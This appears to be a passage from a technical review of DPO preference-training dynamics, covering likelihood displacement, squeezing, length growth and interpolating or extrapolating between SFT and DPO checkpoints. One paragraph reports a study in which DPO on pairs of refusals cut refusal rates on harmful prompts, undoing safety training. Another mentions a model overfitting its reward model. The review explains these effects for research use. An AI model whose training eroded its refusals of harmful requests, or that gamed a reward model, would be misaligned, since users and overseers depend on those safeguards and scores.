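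This happens because of how a model computes logits. The model summarises the text so far in a vector, the hidden embedding, and a token's logit is the inner product of that embedding and the token's own vector. DPO on a pair of one-token answers moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, and the subtraction cancels whatever the two token vectors have in common.

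In a made-up example, each answer has two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis: "No" is $(-1,\,0.2)$, "Never" is $(-1.5,\,1)$ and "Yes" is $(1,\,0.2)$. "No" minus "Never" is $(0.5,\,-0.8)$, and a small step in that direction changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" in the proportions −0.66, −1.55 and +0.34. The logit of "No" falls less than that of "Never", as the loss requires, but only the logit of "Yes" rises (derived here).

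For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score for how similar a pair looks to the model, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{w,k},\ \sum_{k'} h_{l,k'}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k} h_{w,k}\Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{w,k}$ is the hidden embedding just before the $k$-th token of the preferred answer, and $h_{l,k'}$ is the same for the rejected answer. A higher score means the two answers are more similar, and the theory predicts more displacement for such pairs. To test this, the researchers trained a separate model on each of several sets of 512 pairs, drawn from five points in the range of scores. In the main experiments, the probability of the preferred answers fell further for sets with higher scores. For the lowest-scoring sets, preferred answers became more likely. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict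 displacement.

Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two released chat models each write two replies to each harmful prompt, then ran DPO with refusals as the preferred answers. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so most of the training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

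If the probabilities of all refusals changed together and every prompt behaved like the average one, a logit blend of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its DPO-trained version would refuse about 55% of the time at $\alpha=0.5$ and 8% at $\alpha=2$. But DPO on pairs of refusals may also change how the model words them, and the blend could then refuse less often than either model, as in the earlier three-reply example.

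### The squeezing effect

Displacement depends on how the two answers relate to each other. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes the squeezing effect, which needs only a rejected answer and follows from the softmax function. When a gradient step of size $\eta$ lowers the log-probability of one token, it raises the logit of every other token $i$ by $\eta\,p_i$, where $p_i$ is that token's current probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gains the most, and the less likely ones usually lose probability after rescaling.

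Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a step with $\eta=1$ pushes down the last one, the rejected token. The probabilities become 80.3%, 13.9%, 5.6% and 0.2% (derived here). The rejected token loses less than one percentage point, but the top token gains more than ten, nearly all from the second and third tokens, which the step did not target. If the preferred answer begins with one of those two tokens, it can lose probability despite DPO's upward push.

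Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using preference pairs written by other models or people. During DPO, the preferred answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both all became less likely. To find which tokens had gained probability, they recorded the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred answers. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

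The effect is strongest when the rejected answer is already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, also attributes the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already gives little probability. Pairs sampled from the model itself should therefore cause less squeezing than pairs from elsewhere. They can still cause displacement, as they did when Razin and colleagues trained models on refusal pairs sampled from those same models. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis from DPO to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples new answers throughout training.

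Squeezing alone should not cause odd behaviour in blends between the two parent models. In the four-token example, the top token's probability is 70% at $\alpha=0$, 76% at $\alpha=0.5$, 80% at $\alpha=1$ and 87% at $\alpha=2$, so greedy decoding picks the same token at all four settings. With sampling, the text should become less varied as $\alpha$ rises, and extrapolating beyond $\alpha=1$ should make repetition more common.

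### Answers outside the data

Some researchers trace the problem to answers missing from the dataset. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a counterexample with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two 50% each and the third zero. The dataset contains one pair, in which raters prefer the first answer to the second. With $a$ and $b$ as the new probabilities of these two answers, the loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which is lowest whenever $b=0$. A model that gives the first answer 10% and the third 90% therefore minimises the loss. RLHF could never produce that model, because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by some factor, which leaves the third answer at zero.

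The example shows which models minimise the loss, but not which ones training would reach. So Xu and colleagues also trained a small network with eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 11% to 23%. If the probabilities of the other answers all changed by the same factor, a logit blend would give this answer a probability of about 16% at $\alpha=0.5$ and 42% at $\alpha=2$.

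The three-answer case is more striking when blended. Real models never give an answer exactly zero probability, so replace the zeros with one in a million:

| | Reference | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 50% | 99.3% | 34% | 10% |
| Rejected answer | 50% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Answer outside the data | 0.0% | 0.4% | 66% | 90% |

The halfway blend performs far better than either parent model (derived here). The reference model gives the unseen answer almost no probability, the DPO model gives the rejected answer almost none, and the blend gives almost none to either. Above about $\alpha=0.86$, the unseen answer becomes the most likely, and at $\alpha=2$ it has nearly all the probability. So if DPO moves probability to answers that were very unlikely in the reference model, performance should peak between the parents and then drop abruptly. Model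 A shows no such peak because its other answers were already common in the reference model.

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose how training gets to such a point. They calculate that the loss is $\pi_w/\pi_l$ times as sensitive to the rejected answer's probability $\pi_l$ as to the preferred answer's probability $\pi_w$. In model A, that ratio is 100. They argue that as the rejected answer becomes less likely, training mostly lowers its probability further, which also lowers the preferred answer's probability because the two answers share many tokens.

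The first part of this argument depends on the choice of scale. A network's logits enter the loss through log-probabilities, and on that scale the loss always pushes the two answers equally hard in opposite directions (derived here). The explanation must then come from the shared tokens and the softmax.

Their experiments are more persuasive than the formula. In a small network with four prompts and ten answers, the preferred answers first became more likely, then less likely as probability moved to the two answers outside the data. The shift was smallest when both answers in each pair were likely at the start, as they would be if the model had written them. Yan and colleagues then trained Baichuan2-13B on mathematics problems. The share of solutions with full marks rose from 32.2% to 37.1% when the model had written both answers in each pair, and fell to 26.8% when it had written neither.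 For the 33-billion-parameter version, both kinds of data helped, and their results differed by less than one percentage point.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO cannot directly promote a good answer that is missing from the data. The probability of such an answer can rise only as a side effect, so the probability of a bad answer could rise just as easily.

### How the fall continues during training

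Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a modified problem in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. The optimal solution to that problem gives every answer in the data, preferred or not, at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability. This holds if some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward, which is likely when the data has only two answers per prompt.

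The factor $1/e$ comes from the KL divergence, which sums terms of the form $t\log t$, where $t$ is the new probability divided by the old. That function is lowest at $t=1/e$. The alternative, SquaredPO, uses $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. In effect, it gives each answer its own $\beta$, the usual $\beta$ divided by $t$, so this $\beta$ doubles when the answer's probability halves.

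Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on pairs of summaries for four epochs, and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on general questions. Both runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The table covers only the preferred answers that became less likely in the first epoch, and gives the share whose probability kept falling.

| | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, SquaredPO | Qwen2-0.5B, DPO | Qwen2-0.5B, SquaredPO |
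|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell again in epoch 2 | 99.99% | 10.91% | 93.72% | 25.56% |
| Fell in every epoch to the fourth | 99.63% | 4.21% | 35.57% | 1.64% |

For Llama, the decline in the probability of preferred answers under DPO was almost perfectly consistent. If extrapolation acts like further training in the same direction, these answers should keep losing probability above $\alpha=1$. Summary quality hints at the result, since GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch but only 34.7% after four. For SquaredPO the figure stayed near 51%. The Qwen results are a reason for caution about the extrapolation prediction, since only about a third of the answers that lost probability kept losing it throughout.

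In other runs, such as those in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the log-probability of preferred answers rises slowly before it declines, while that of rejected answers falls from the start. If blending the weights of the first and last checkpoints roughly retraced this path, some intermediate blend would make preferred answers more likely than either checkpoint does, much like stopping training early. But training does not usually follow a straight line through the weights, so this needs testing against the saved checkpoints.

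### Longer answers than any in the data

DPO also tends to make answers longer. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on two datasets in which preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones. The averages were 79.6 and 75.7 tokens in a set of conversations, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of summaries. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, and many were longer than almost any answer raters had compared. Lower values of $\beta$ produced longer answers.

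Here too, probability moves to answers outside the data, but in a known direction, towards longer answers. The raters slightly preferred longer answers among those of ordinary length, and the model extended this preference to lengths they never saw. Park and colleagues added a term to the loss that subtracts a fixed amount of reward per token, which kept answers much closer in length to those of the SFT checkpoint. When they compared models with similar answer lengths, this version won up to 20% more of its comparisons.

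Under the constant-stopping model used earlier, if the SFT checkpoint averages 80 tokens and the DPO model 160, a logit blend averages 113 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 320 at $\alpha=2$. Interpolation should therefore shorten the DPO model's answers predictably, and extrapolation should lengthen them quickly. There is some support for this, since researchers have seen answers grow in models with extrapolated weights, as the next section describes. The growth also complicates scoring. Park and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.96 between how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers and how many different tokens they contain, so a blend can score better just by writing more.

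### Changing β is different from blending

Liu and colleagues showed that, for exact optima, raising $\beta$ and lowering $\alpha$ are equivalent ways to bring a model closer to its reference, but the effect of $\beta$ in DPO is less reliable. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, argue that a well-behaved trade-off should return the reference model at one extreme and move gradually towards a preference-based model at the other. That model should either give answers in proportion to human preferences or always give the single best answer. They find that DPO does not fully meet these criteria.

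The reason is easiest to see with one pair of answers (derived here). Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefer $y_w$, and let $g$ be the gap between the two log-ratios. The average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta g)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta g),\qquad\text{lowest at}\qquad g=\frac1\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 75% of raters prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ ($p = 0.75$), the ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds of $y_w$ against $y_l$ by 3 at $\beta=1$, and by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, at $\beta=0.1$. As $\beta$ grows, the gap $g$ shrinks to zero and the odds return to those of the reference model. But most datasets have only one label per pair, which makes $p$ equal to 1. The best gap is then infinite at every $\beta$, so raising $\beta$ no longer returns the ideal model's odds to those of the reference model.

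*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), an earlier version of the analysis, finds that a related method called IPO interpolates under broader conditions, including with such one-sided labels. IPO trains the model toward a fixed gap, which is smaller when the penalty is larger. According to the same paper, real DPO models still resemble their reference models because of constraints that are not part of the loss. One obvious candidate is that training stops long before any gap becomes infinite.

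Blending avoids this difficulty because its endpoints are the two models themselves. Blends may therefore interpolate between the models even though varying $\beta$ does not. Retraining at other values of $\beta$ also might not change the model smoothly, even if a series of blends does.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty divided by the noise in the raters' choices, and it also scales the gradient. At the start of training, the gradient with respect to the gap has size $\beta/2$, so with plain gradient descent a higher $\beta$ makes the first step away from the reference larger. By contrast, changing $\alpha$ only rescales the change that one finished training run has made.

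Hu, Kong and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions about the data, a broad family of losses that includes DPO cannot improve a reference model on prompts where it is poor without making it worse on prompts where it is already optimal. This suggests another source of peaks. A blend might keep most of the improvement where the reference model was poor and undo most of the damage where it was optimal, and so score higher on average than either parent.

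### When DPO and RLHF agree

The formula for the optimum comes from RLHF, so it matters whether DPO finds the same model. Xu and colleagues prove that every RLHF solution also minimises the DPO loss, but that some models minimise the DPO loss without being RLHF solutions. These extra solutions, like the one in their three-answer case, exist because the data does not cover every answer.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, focus on the reference model. Let $\delta_\pi=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, which is positive when a model gives the preferred answer more probability than the rejected one. The optimum formula gives

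$$\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, the optimum may still favour it. For example, if the rejected answer starts out 100 times as likely as the preferred one and earns one unit less reward, it is still about 37 times as likely at the optimum for $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.1$, the preferred answer is far more likely. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the optimum favours the preferred answer for every pair. Otherwise, they argue, DPO can lower its loss by improving on the reference model while still favouring the rejected answer.

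This risk is real, but the claim about equivalence is too strong. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average loss on a pair is lowest when $\beta g$ equals the difference in reward, as in the equation above, whichever answer comes out ahead (derived here). Their condition is better understood as a test of whether the shared optimum is good. The equivalence itself fails when the data lacks coverage or, as with single labels, does not reflect how divided raters are.

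If DPO narrows the gap between two answers but leaves the rejected one more likely, extrapolating past the tuned model ($\alpha>1$) can correct their ranking. In a whole-answer blend, $\delta$ changes linearly with $\alpha$. If the rejected answer is 100 times as likely as the preferred one in the reference model and 10 times as likely after DPO, the two are equally likely at $\alpha=2$, and the preferred answer is 10 times as likely at $\alpha=3$. Interpolation would not correct the ranking, because both parent models rank the answers the same way.

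### Harmless displacement and ways to limit it

A fall in the probability of preferred answers is often harmless. People rarely need a model to reproduce one exact text, and any particular answer of ordinary length is very unlikely anyway. If the probability goes to good paraphrases, users will not notice. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many models at following general instructions, which suggests that displacement is usually benign there. Pipano and colleagues' results for short training are consistent with this. After one epoch of DPO, many preferred answers had become much less likely, but the model did about as well on standard benchmarks as the SquaredPO version. Repeated epochs did damage the model.

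Several changes to training reduce displacement. The most common is to add an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards raising the preferred answer's probability. In the refusal experiment this prevented the drop, though filtering by CHES raised refusal rates further. A related method, DPOP, penalises falls in the preferred answer's probability. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024), a strong version stopped the fall completely, but the model then ranked preferred answers above rejected ones considerably less often. In the small-scale comparison in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), DPOP kept the probability of preferred answers level, while DPO with an SFT term raised it.

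Other methods limit how strongly DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the preferred and rejected answers before starting DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer unlikely. This made the model slightly worse at first, but after four epochs of DPO its answers beat those of the ordinary pipeline 69% of the time with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Yan and colleagues gave rejected answers a separate, lower $\beta$, which helped up to a point. *GAW-PO* (2026) reduces the weight of rejected tokens whose gradients align with preferred behaviour, and stays stable at values of $\beta$ where ordinary DPO deteriorates.

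These variants could also show whether displacement makes a blend misbehave. A researcher could train one model with DPO and another with SquaredPO from the same SFT checkpoint on the same pairs, then blend each with that checkpoint. If extrapolation fails only for the DPO model, displacement is a likely cause. If both fail at similar distances from the checkpoint, something else is probably the cause.

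## Experiments on weights between SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints

The guarantees for logit blends do not automatically apply to weight interpolation, but they should hold approximately when training changes the weights only slightly, as DPO usually does. Weight blends between an SFT checkpoint and its DPO successor are therefore some of the clearest evidence on how preference-tuned models blend.

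### Why a small weight change acts like a logit blend

Fix the text so far, let $h(\theta)$ be the logits for the next token, and write $\Delta=\theta_1-\theta_0$ for the change in weights from the earlier model to the later one. A Taylor expansion describes the logits near $\theta_0$ by a slope and a curvature:

$$h(\theta_0+\alpha\Delta)\approx h_0+\alpha s+\tfrac12\alpha^2 q$$

Here $s$ is the rate at which the logits start to change along $\Delta$, and $q$ is the rate at which that rate itself changes. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the later model's logits, $h_1\approx h_0+s+\tfrac12 q$. The logit blend $(1-\alpha)h_0+\alpha h_1$ is therefore about $h_0+\alpha s+\tfrac12\alpha q$, and subtracting it from the weight blend leaves

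$$\text{weight blend}-\text{logit blend}\approx-\tfrac12\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,q$$

The slope $s$ cancels, so the two kinds of blend differ only because of the curvature $q$ (derived here). Halving the change in weights halves $s$ but divides $q$ by four, which is why the two blends agree so well when the weights change little. The difference is $-q/8$ at $\alpha=0.5$, but it grows quickly under extrapolation, to $q$ at $\alpha=2$ and $36q$ at $\alpha=9$. One of the experiments below uses $\alpha=9$, where the neglected higher-order terms may matter too.

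A toy network with two weights in sequence, whose logit is their product, shows that interpolating weights can give almost the same result as interpolating logits or a very different one. If training moves both weights from 1 to 1.1, the logit goes from 1 to 1.21. Averaging the weights then gives a logit of 1.1025, close to the 1.105 from averaging the logits. If training instead moves both weights from 1 to −1, the logit is 1 in both models, but the averaged weights are zero, so the logit is also zero (derived here). Weight interpolation can therefore lower the logit between two models that behave identically, while logit interpolation cannot.

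When the curvature is small, a weaker version of the floor on a fixed text's probability still holds. If every logit of the weight blend is within $\varepsilon$ of the logit blend's, each token's log-probability differs by at most $2\varepsilon$ between the two blends. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a token's probability can be up to about 2% below the floor, and the probability of a 100-token text can be below it by a factor of up to $e^2$, or about 7 (derived here).

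Even with no curvature, a benchmark score may not follow a straight line. The three-token example had a peak under exact logit interpolation, so a peak in a weight blend is not by itself evidence that averaging the weights did anything beyond interpolating the logits.

*Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2022) is an early comparison of the two methods. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. They added $\alpha$ times the difference between the two copies to the original GPT-2, once in the weights and once in the logits. For $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, the two methods gave almost identical curves for the sentiment of the generated text and for its perplexity (how unlikely the text is under another model). They offer a first-order explanation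 like the one above.

Their experiment involved no preference training, and $\alpha$ scaled the difference added to the original model, with $\alpha=1$ adding all of it, rather than setting the shares of two parent models. Two methods can also produce the same average sentiment with different logits. Liu and colleagues found that weight blends of preference-tuned models performed worse than logit blends, so agreement between the two methods cannot be assumed.

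### How far DPO moves the weights

A later version of *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the Frobenius norm to measure how much each stage of training changed the weights of Zephyr-7B, an open model with separate base, SFT and DPO checkpoints. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The normalised version divides that sum by the number of weights before taking the root, which gives the typical change in a single weight.

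| Change | Frobenius norm | Normalised norm |
|---|---|---|
| Base model to SFT checkpoint | 0.9882 | 0.0001955 |
| SFT checkpoint to DPO model | 0.0357 | 0.000006348 |
| Base model to DPO model | 0.9889 | 0.0001965 |

SFT changed the weights about 28 times as much as DPO did. Saving a blend in a low-precision format can round away part of a change as small as DPO's.

The norms in the table are almost certainly averages over the model's tensors, or arrays of weights, rather than distances for the whole model (derived here). Zheng and colleagues define both norms for a single tensor and do not state how they combined the tensors. For any one tensor, the plain norm divided by the normalised norm is the square root of the number of weights. The ratios in the table correspond to tensors of 25 to 32 million weights, while the model has about 7 billion. If the normalised values are typical of the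 whole network, the full distances are nearer 16 for SFT and 0.5 for DPO. Comparisons between rows should still hold roughly, provided that all three rows use the same averaging.

Moving 10% of the way from a DPO model to its base model ($\alpha=0.9$) covers a distance of about 0.099, which is 2.8 times the entire change made by DPO (3.1 times using the normalised norms). The blend keeps 90% of both the SFT change and the DPO change, but SFT moved the weights so much further that nearly all of the movement undoes SFT (derived here). No value of $\alpha$ removes DPO and leaves SFT in place. If a blend at $\alpha=0.9$ behaves strangely, slightly weakened SFT is at least as plausible a cause as slightly weakened DPO. The same problem affects blends of released base and chat models.

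However, the distance between two models' weights does not reliably predict how differently they behave. The short DPO step doubled Zephyr's win rate on a standard test of chat quality, from 8.7% to 17.3%.

### Between the SFT checkpoint and the DPO model

Zheng and colleagues' method, ExPO, makes a stronger assumption than linear logits. They apply the Taylor expansion to performance itself. If training improved performance and the change in weights was small, performance should rise steadily from $\alpha=0$ to $\alpha=1$ and keep rising for some distance beyond.

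They tested the first half of this prediction on released models, including Zephyr (trained with DPO) and InternLM2 and Starling (both trained with RLHF). Two reward models scored the blends' answers to prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. The blends produced fluent text, and their scores lay between those of the parent models and rose with $\alpha$.

For Zephyr, this experiment isolates the effect of DPO, because DPO started from exactly the SFT checkpoint used here. Reward neither peaks nor dips between the two checkpoints. But reward is the score least likely to do either, since it resembles what preference training is designed to raise. A mathematics or knowledge score could still peak between the same checkpoints.

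Zheng and colleagues ran six such benchmarks, but only on the SFT checkpoints, the tuned models and the extrapolated ones. For the Zephyr runs, DPO raised scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and lowered them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Extrapolation raised TruthfulQA scores further and lowered GSM8K scores further. The GSM8K results fit a steady decline as $\alpha$ increases, but the score could still peak between $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$, where nothing was measured.

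### Beyond the DPO model

Extrapolation gave the more surprising results. Starting from the same SFT checkpoint, Zheng and colleagues trained new DPO models for 10%, 20% and 40% of Zephyr's 478 steps, and used the released Zephyr DPO model as the fully trained version. They extrapolated each model away from the SFT checkpoint and chose $\alpha$ by reward on 1,000 UltraFeedback prompts.

They then tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a GPT-4 baseline. The win rates below include a correction for the judge's preference for longer answers. The SFT checkpoint's reward was 3.42. The straight-line column shows the reward obtained by extending the line from that score through the DPO model's score to the chosen $\alpha$ (calculated for this report).

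| DPO steps | Best α | Reward, DPO model | Reward, straight-line prediction | Reward, extrapolated | Win rate, DPO model (%) | Win rate, extrapolated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 3.97 | 8.4 | 6.57 | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 4.70 | 7.9 | 6.95 | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 5.77 | 6.9 | 6.75 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 6.16 | 7.0 | 6.52 | 17.3 | 20.2 |

The model trained for 20% of the steps and then extrapolated had a win rate four percentage points higher than the fully trained model. Training and extrapolating it, including the search for $\alpha$, took about 3 GPU hours, compared with 12 for full training. With 805 instructions, chance variation in one of these win rates is at most about 1.4 points (derived here), so the lead is probably real for these two models, but there was only one training run at each length.

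The models extrapolated from 10% and 40% of the steps had slightly lower win rates than the fully trained model, though chance could explain the differences. All four extrapolated models had higher rewards than the fully trained model. The win rates do not support the conclusion that extrapolation always replaces most of the training, although the rewards alone would suggest it.

All the rewards fall below the straight line, and the gap is largest at $\alpha=9$. Negative curvature in performance would produce roughly this pattern. At $\alpha=9$ the first-order approximation correctly predicts an improvement over the DPO model but overstates its size by more than half, predicting a gain of 4.4 when the actual gain is 2.6.

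### Where extrapolation stops working

As $\alpha$ grows, reward rises to a maximum and then falls steeply. For the model trained for 10% of the steps, Zheng and colleagues found that $\alpha=6$ and $\alpha=11$ clearly beat the unextrapolated model, with the maximum near $\alpha=9$. For the 20% model, the maximum was near $\alpha=3.5$, and at $\alpha=5$ the result was already worse than with no extrapolation.

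The 40% model shows the most abrupt change. Its reward on the UltraFeedback prompts rose from 5.30 at $\alpha=1$ to 5.80 at $\alpha=1.5$, then fell below 5.30 at $\alpha=1.6$.

A smooth curvature term doesn't easily explain such a drop, because the gap between weight and logit blends grows by only about 28% between $\alpha=1.5$ and $\alpha=1.6$ (derived here). Zheng and colleagues report that when $\alpha$ is too large, the models produce gibberish or fail to stop. The "NetMessage" calculation shows how these failures can begin suddenly, since a token with negligible probability can become dominant over a small range of $\alpha$.

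Their sampling settings may sharpen the change further. At each step, they sampled from at most 40 tokens, and only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. This excludes a nonsense token until its probability is high enough to fall within those limits. Recording the probabilities of such tokens as $\alpha$ increases would test this explanation, since they should rise well before any gibberish appears.

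### Training settings and the best distance

Zheng and colleagues then varied the training of the 20% model. By default, training used one epoch (one pass through the data), a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and the AdamW optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates. They measured reward and answer length on the UltraFeedback prompts.

| Training of the 20% model | Reward, α = 1 | Best α | Reward, best α | Tokens per answer, α = 1 | Tokens per answer, best α |
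|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.37 | 3.5 | 6.08 | 294 | 567 |
| 2 epochs | 4.93 | 1.3 | 5.06 | 338 | 362 |
| 3 epochs | 4.47 | none above 1 | – | 323 | – |
| Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.20 | 1.5 | 5.54 | 374 | 495 |
| Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.33 | 1.4 | 5.52 | 365 | 434 |
| AdaGrad optimiser | 3.42 | 16 | 6.25 | 246 | 603 |
| RMSprop optimiser | 4.88 | 1.4 | 5.08 | 344 | 381 |

Every change that improved the DPO model itself made the best extrapolated model worse. AdaGrad barely improved on the SFT checkpoint in the same number of steps, but it gave the best overall result after a sixteenfold extrapolation. Extrapolation is therefore not equivalent to training harder. Doubling the learning rate raised the reward to 5.20, while extrapolating the default run raised it to 6.08.

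Zheng and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using the same prompts and reward model that produced these scores, which slightly favours extrapolation. That choice could partly explain gains of 0.13 or 0.2, but not the gain of 1.71 in the default run.

They offer two explanations. More training may make the weight change too large for the first-order approximation, or it may teach the model accidental features of the data, especially a preference for length, so that the change points in a worse direction. The epoch and learning-rate experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both settings lengthened the answers and plausibly increased the size of the change.

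A further experiment better supports the explanation based on direction. Zheng and colleagues sorted the preference pairs so that training began with those whose preferred answer was longer than the rejected one by the largest margin. With 10% of the steps, the DPO model trained on these pairs scored 4.62, compared with 3.59 for a model trained on random pairs. Extrapolation raised the first score only to 4.69 but raised the second to 5.82. With 40% of the steps, no amount of extrapolation improved the length-biased model. Each comparison used the same number of steps, so the order of the data made the difference, though it may also have changed how far the weights moved.

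Likelihood displacement could also contribute. Pipano and colleagues found that repeated epochs of DPO kept lowering the probability of preferred answers, and here extrapolation gave no gain after three epochs. Reward and length cannot show whether preferred answers had become less likely in these models, so the link is only a guess.

### Longer answers

Extrapolation lengthened the answers in every case where it raised the reward. The default 20% model's answers grew from 294 tokens to 567, well above the average of 319 for preferred answers in the training data. This continues DPO's existing length bias.

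Some of the apparent improvement therefore comes from longer responses. For the 10% model, extrapolation raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate by 12.0 points but the length-corrected win rate by only 5.8. For the 20% model, the gains were 14.2 and 8.4 points. The corrected gains are still substantial, although the correction may not remove the whole effect of a doubling in length.

The constant-stopping model described earlier predicts that answer length grows exponentially with $\alpha$. The randomly sampled runs allow a rough check. For the models trained for 10%, 20% and 40% of the steps, answer length rose from 262, 294 and 407 tokens at $\alpha=1$ to 541, 567 and 594 tokens at their best values of $\alpha$. To fit the formula, the SFT checkpoint would need an average length of 239, 226 or 191 tokens respectively (derived here). These lengths should be equal because all three runs share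 one SFT checkpoint, so the formula is only approximately right, and answers in the 40% run grew faster than the other two runs would suggest.

### Other models, and outright failures

Zheng and colleagues also extrapolated twelve finished models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, trying $\alpha$ from 1.1 to 1.5. All twelve improved on AlpacaEval and on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations. For the five trained by ordinary DPO, which uses preference pairs collected in advance, the length-corrected win rate rose by 0.8 to 4.5 points. For seven of the twelve models, the best $\alpha$ was 1.5, the highest value they tried, so the true optimum may be higher.

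Next they took models that other researchers had trained with seven alternatives to DPO, each applied to two SFT checkpoints. Extrapolation raised the reward in 13 of the 14 cases, by between 0.02 and 0.71. With one of the seven methods, the length-penalised version of DPO by Park and colleagues, the reward rose by 0.20 and 0.39. The benefit does not seem to depend on DPO's loss, and penalising length during training does not remove it.

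When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated from a base model through its SFT checkpoint, the resulting model usually failed to improve and sometimes collapsed, struggling to end its answers or producing formatting tokens in the wrong places. They suspect that SFT moves the weights too far, which is consistent with the Zephyr norms.

Storm-7B collapsed even at $\alpha=1.1$. Its developers had trained it through three rounds of DPO, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the reward model used in that training. At $\alpha=1.1$ the curvature term in the logits is only about $0.055q$, so either the curvature was very large or the finished model was already close to collapse (derived here). Interpolating back towards its starting point would help distinguish these explanations, because a model already close to collapse should become more stable just below $\alpha=1$.

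### Trading reward against distance

A blend can be useful without scoring higher than the preference-tuned model, if it gives up little reward and stays much closer to the starting model. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, use interpolation for this purpose. Their method trains Gemma 7B with reinforcement learning and merges weights at three points:

1. During each training run, the KL penalty measures distance from a running average of the model's own recent weights, so the reference moves as training proceeds.
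2. After several independent runs from the same start, SLERP merges the resulting changes into one model.
3. Linear interpolation then moves the merged model back towards the starting point.

Sliding $\alpha$ from 1 to 0 in the third step produces a series of models, from high reward and high KL divergence to low reward and low KL divergence. Plotting reward against KL divergence for these models gives a reward–KL front. Ramé and colleagues report that the blends earn more reward than ordinary reinforcement learning runs at the same KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint. They then start another round from a model partway along the front, which improves the front again.

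Such a front gets its shape because, near the starting model, the gain in reward grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while KL divergence grows in proportion to $\alpha^2$. In the earlier two-answer example, where preference training raised the probability of answer A from 50% to 73.1%, the halfway blend gives A 62.2%. It keeps 53% of the gain in reward at 27% of the KL divergence (derived here).

For an exactly optimal model, whole-answer blends trace the best possible front, because each blend is the optimum at some penalty. Weight interpolation should come close to that front as long as the first-order argument holds.

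The third step therefore gives no example of a blend that beats both parents on reward. Ramé and colleagues report that the SLERP merge in the second step earns more reward than the separate runs it combines, but those runs are all preference-tuned models. On the line back to the starting point, an intermediate blend beats an ordinary training checkpoint at the same KL divergence, but that checkpoint is not one of its parents. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of interpolation, since the merged model benefits from the moving reference and from several training runs. The preference training is RLHF, so the result carries over to DPO only by analogy.

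### Lines between models tuned for safety

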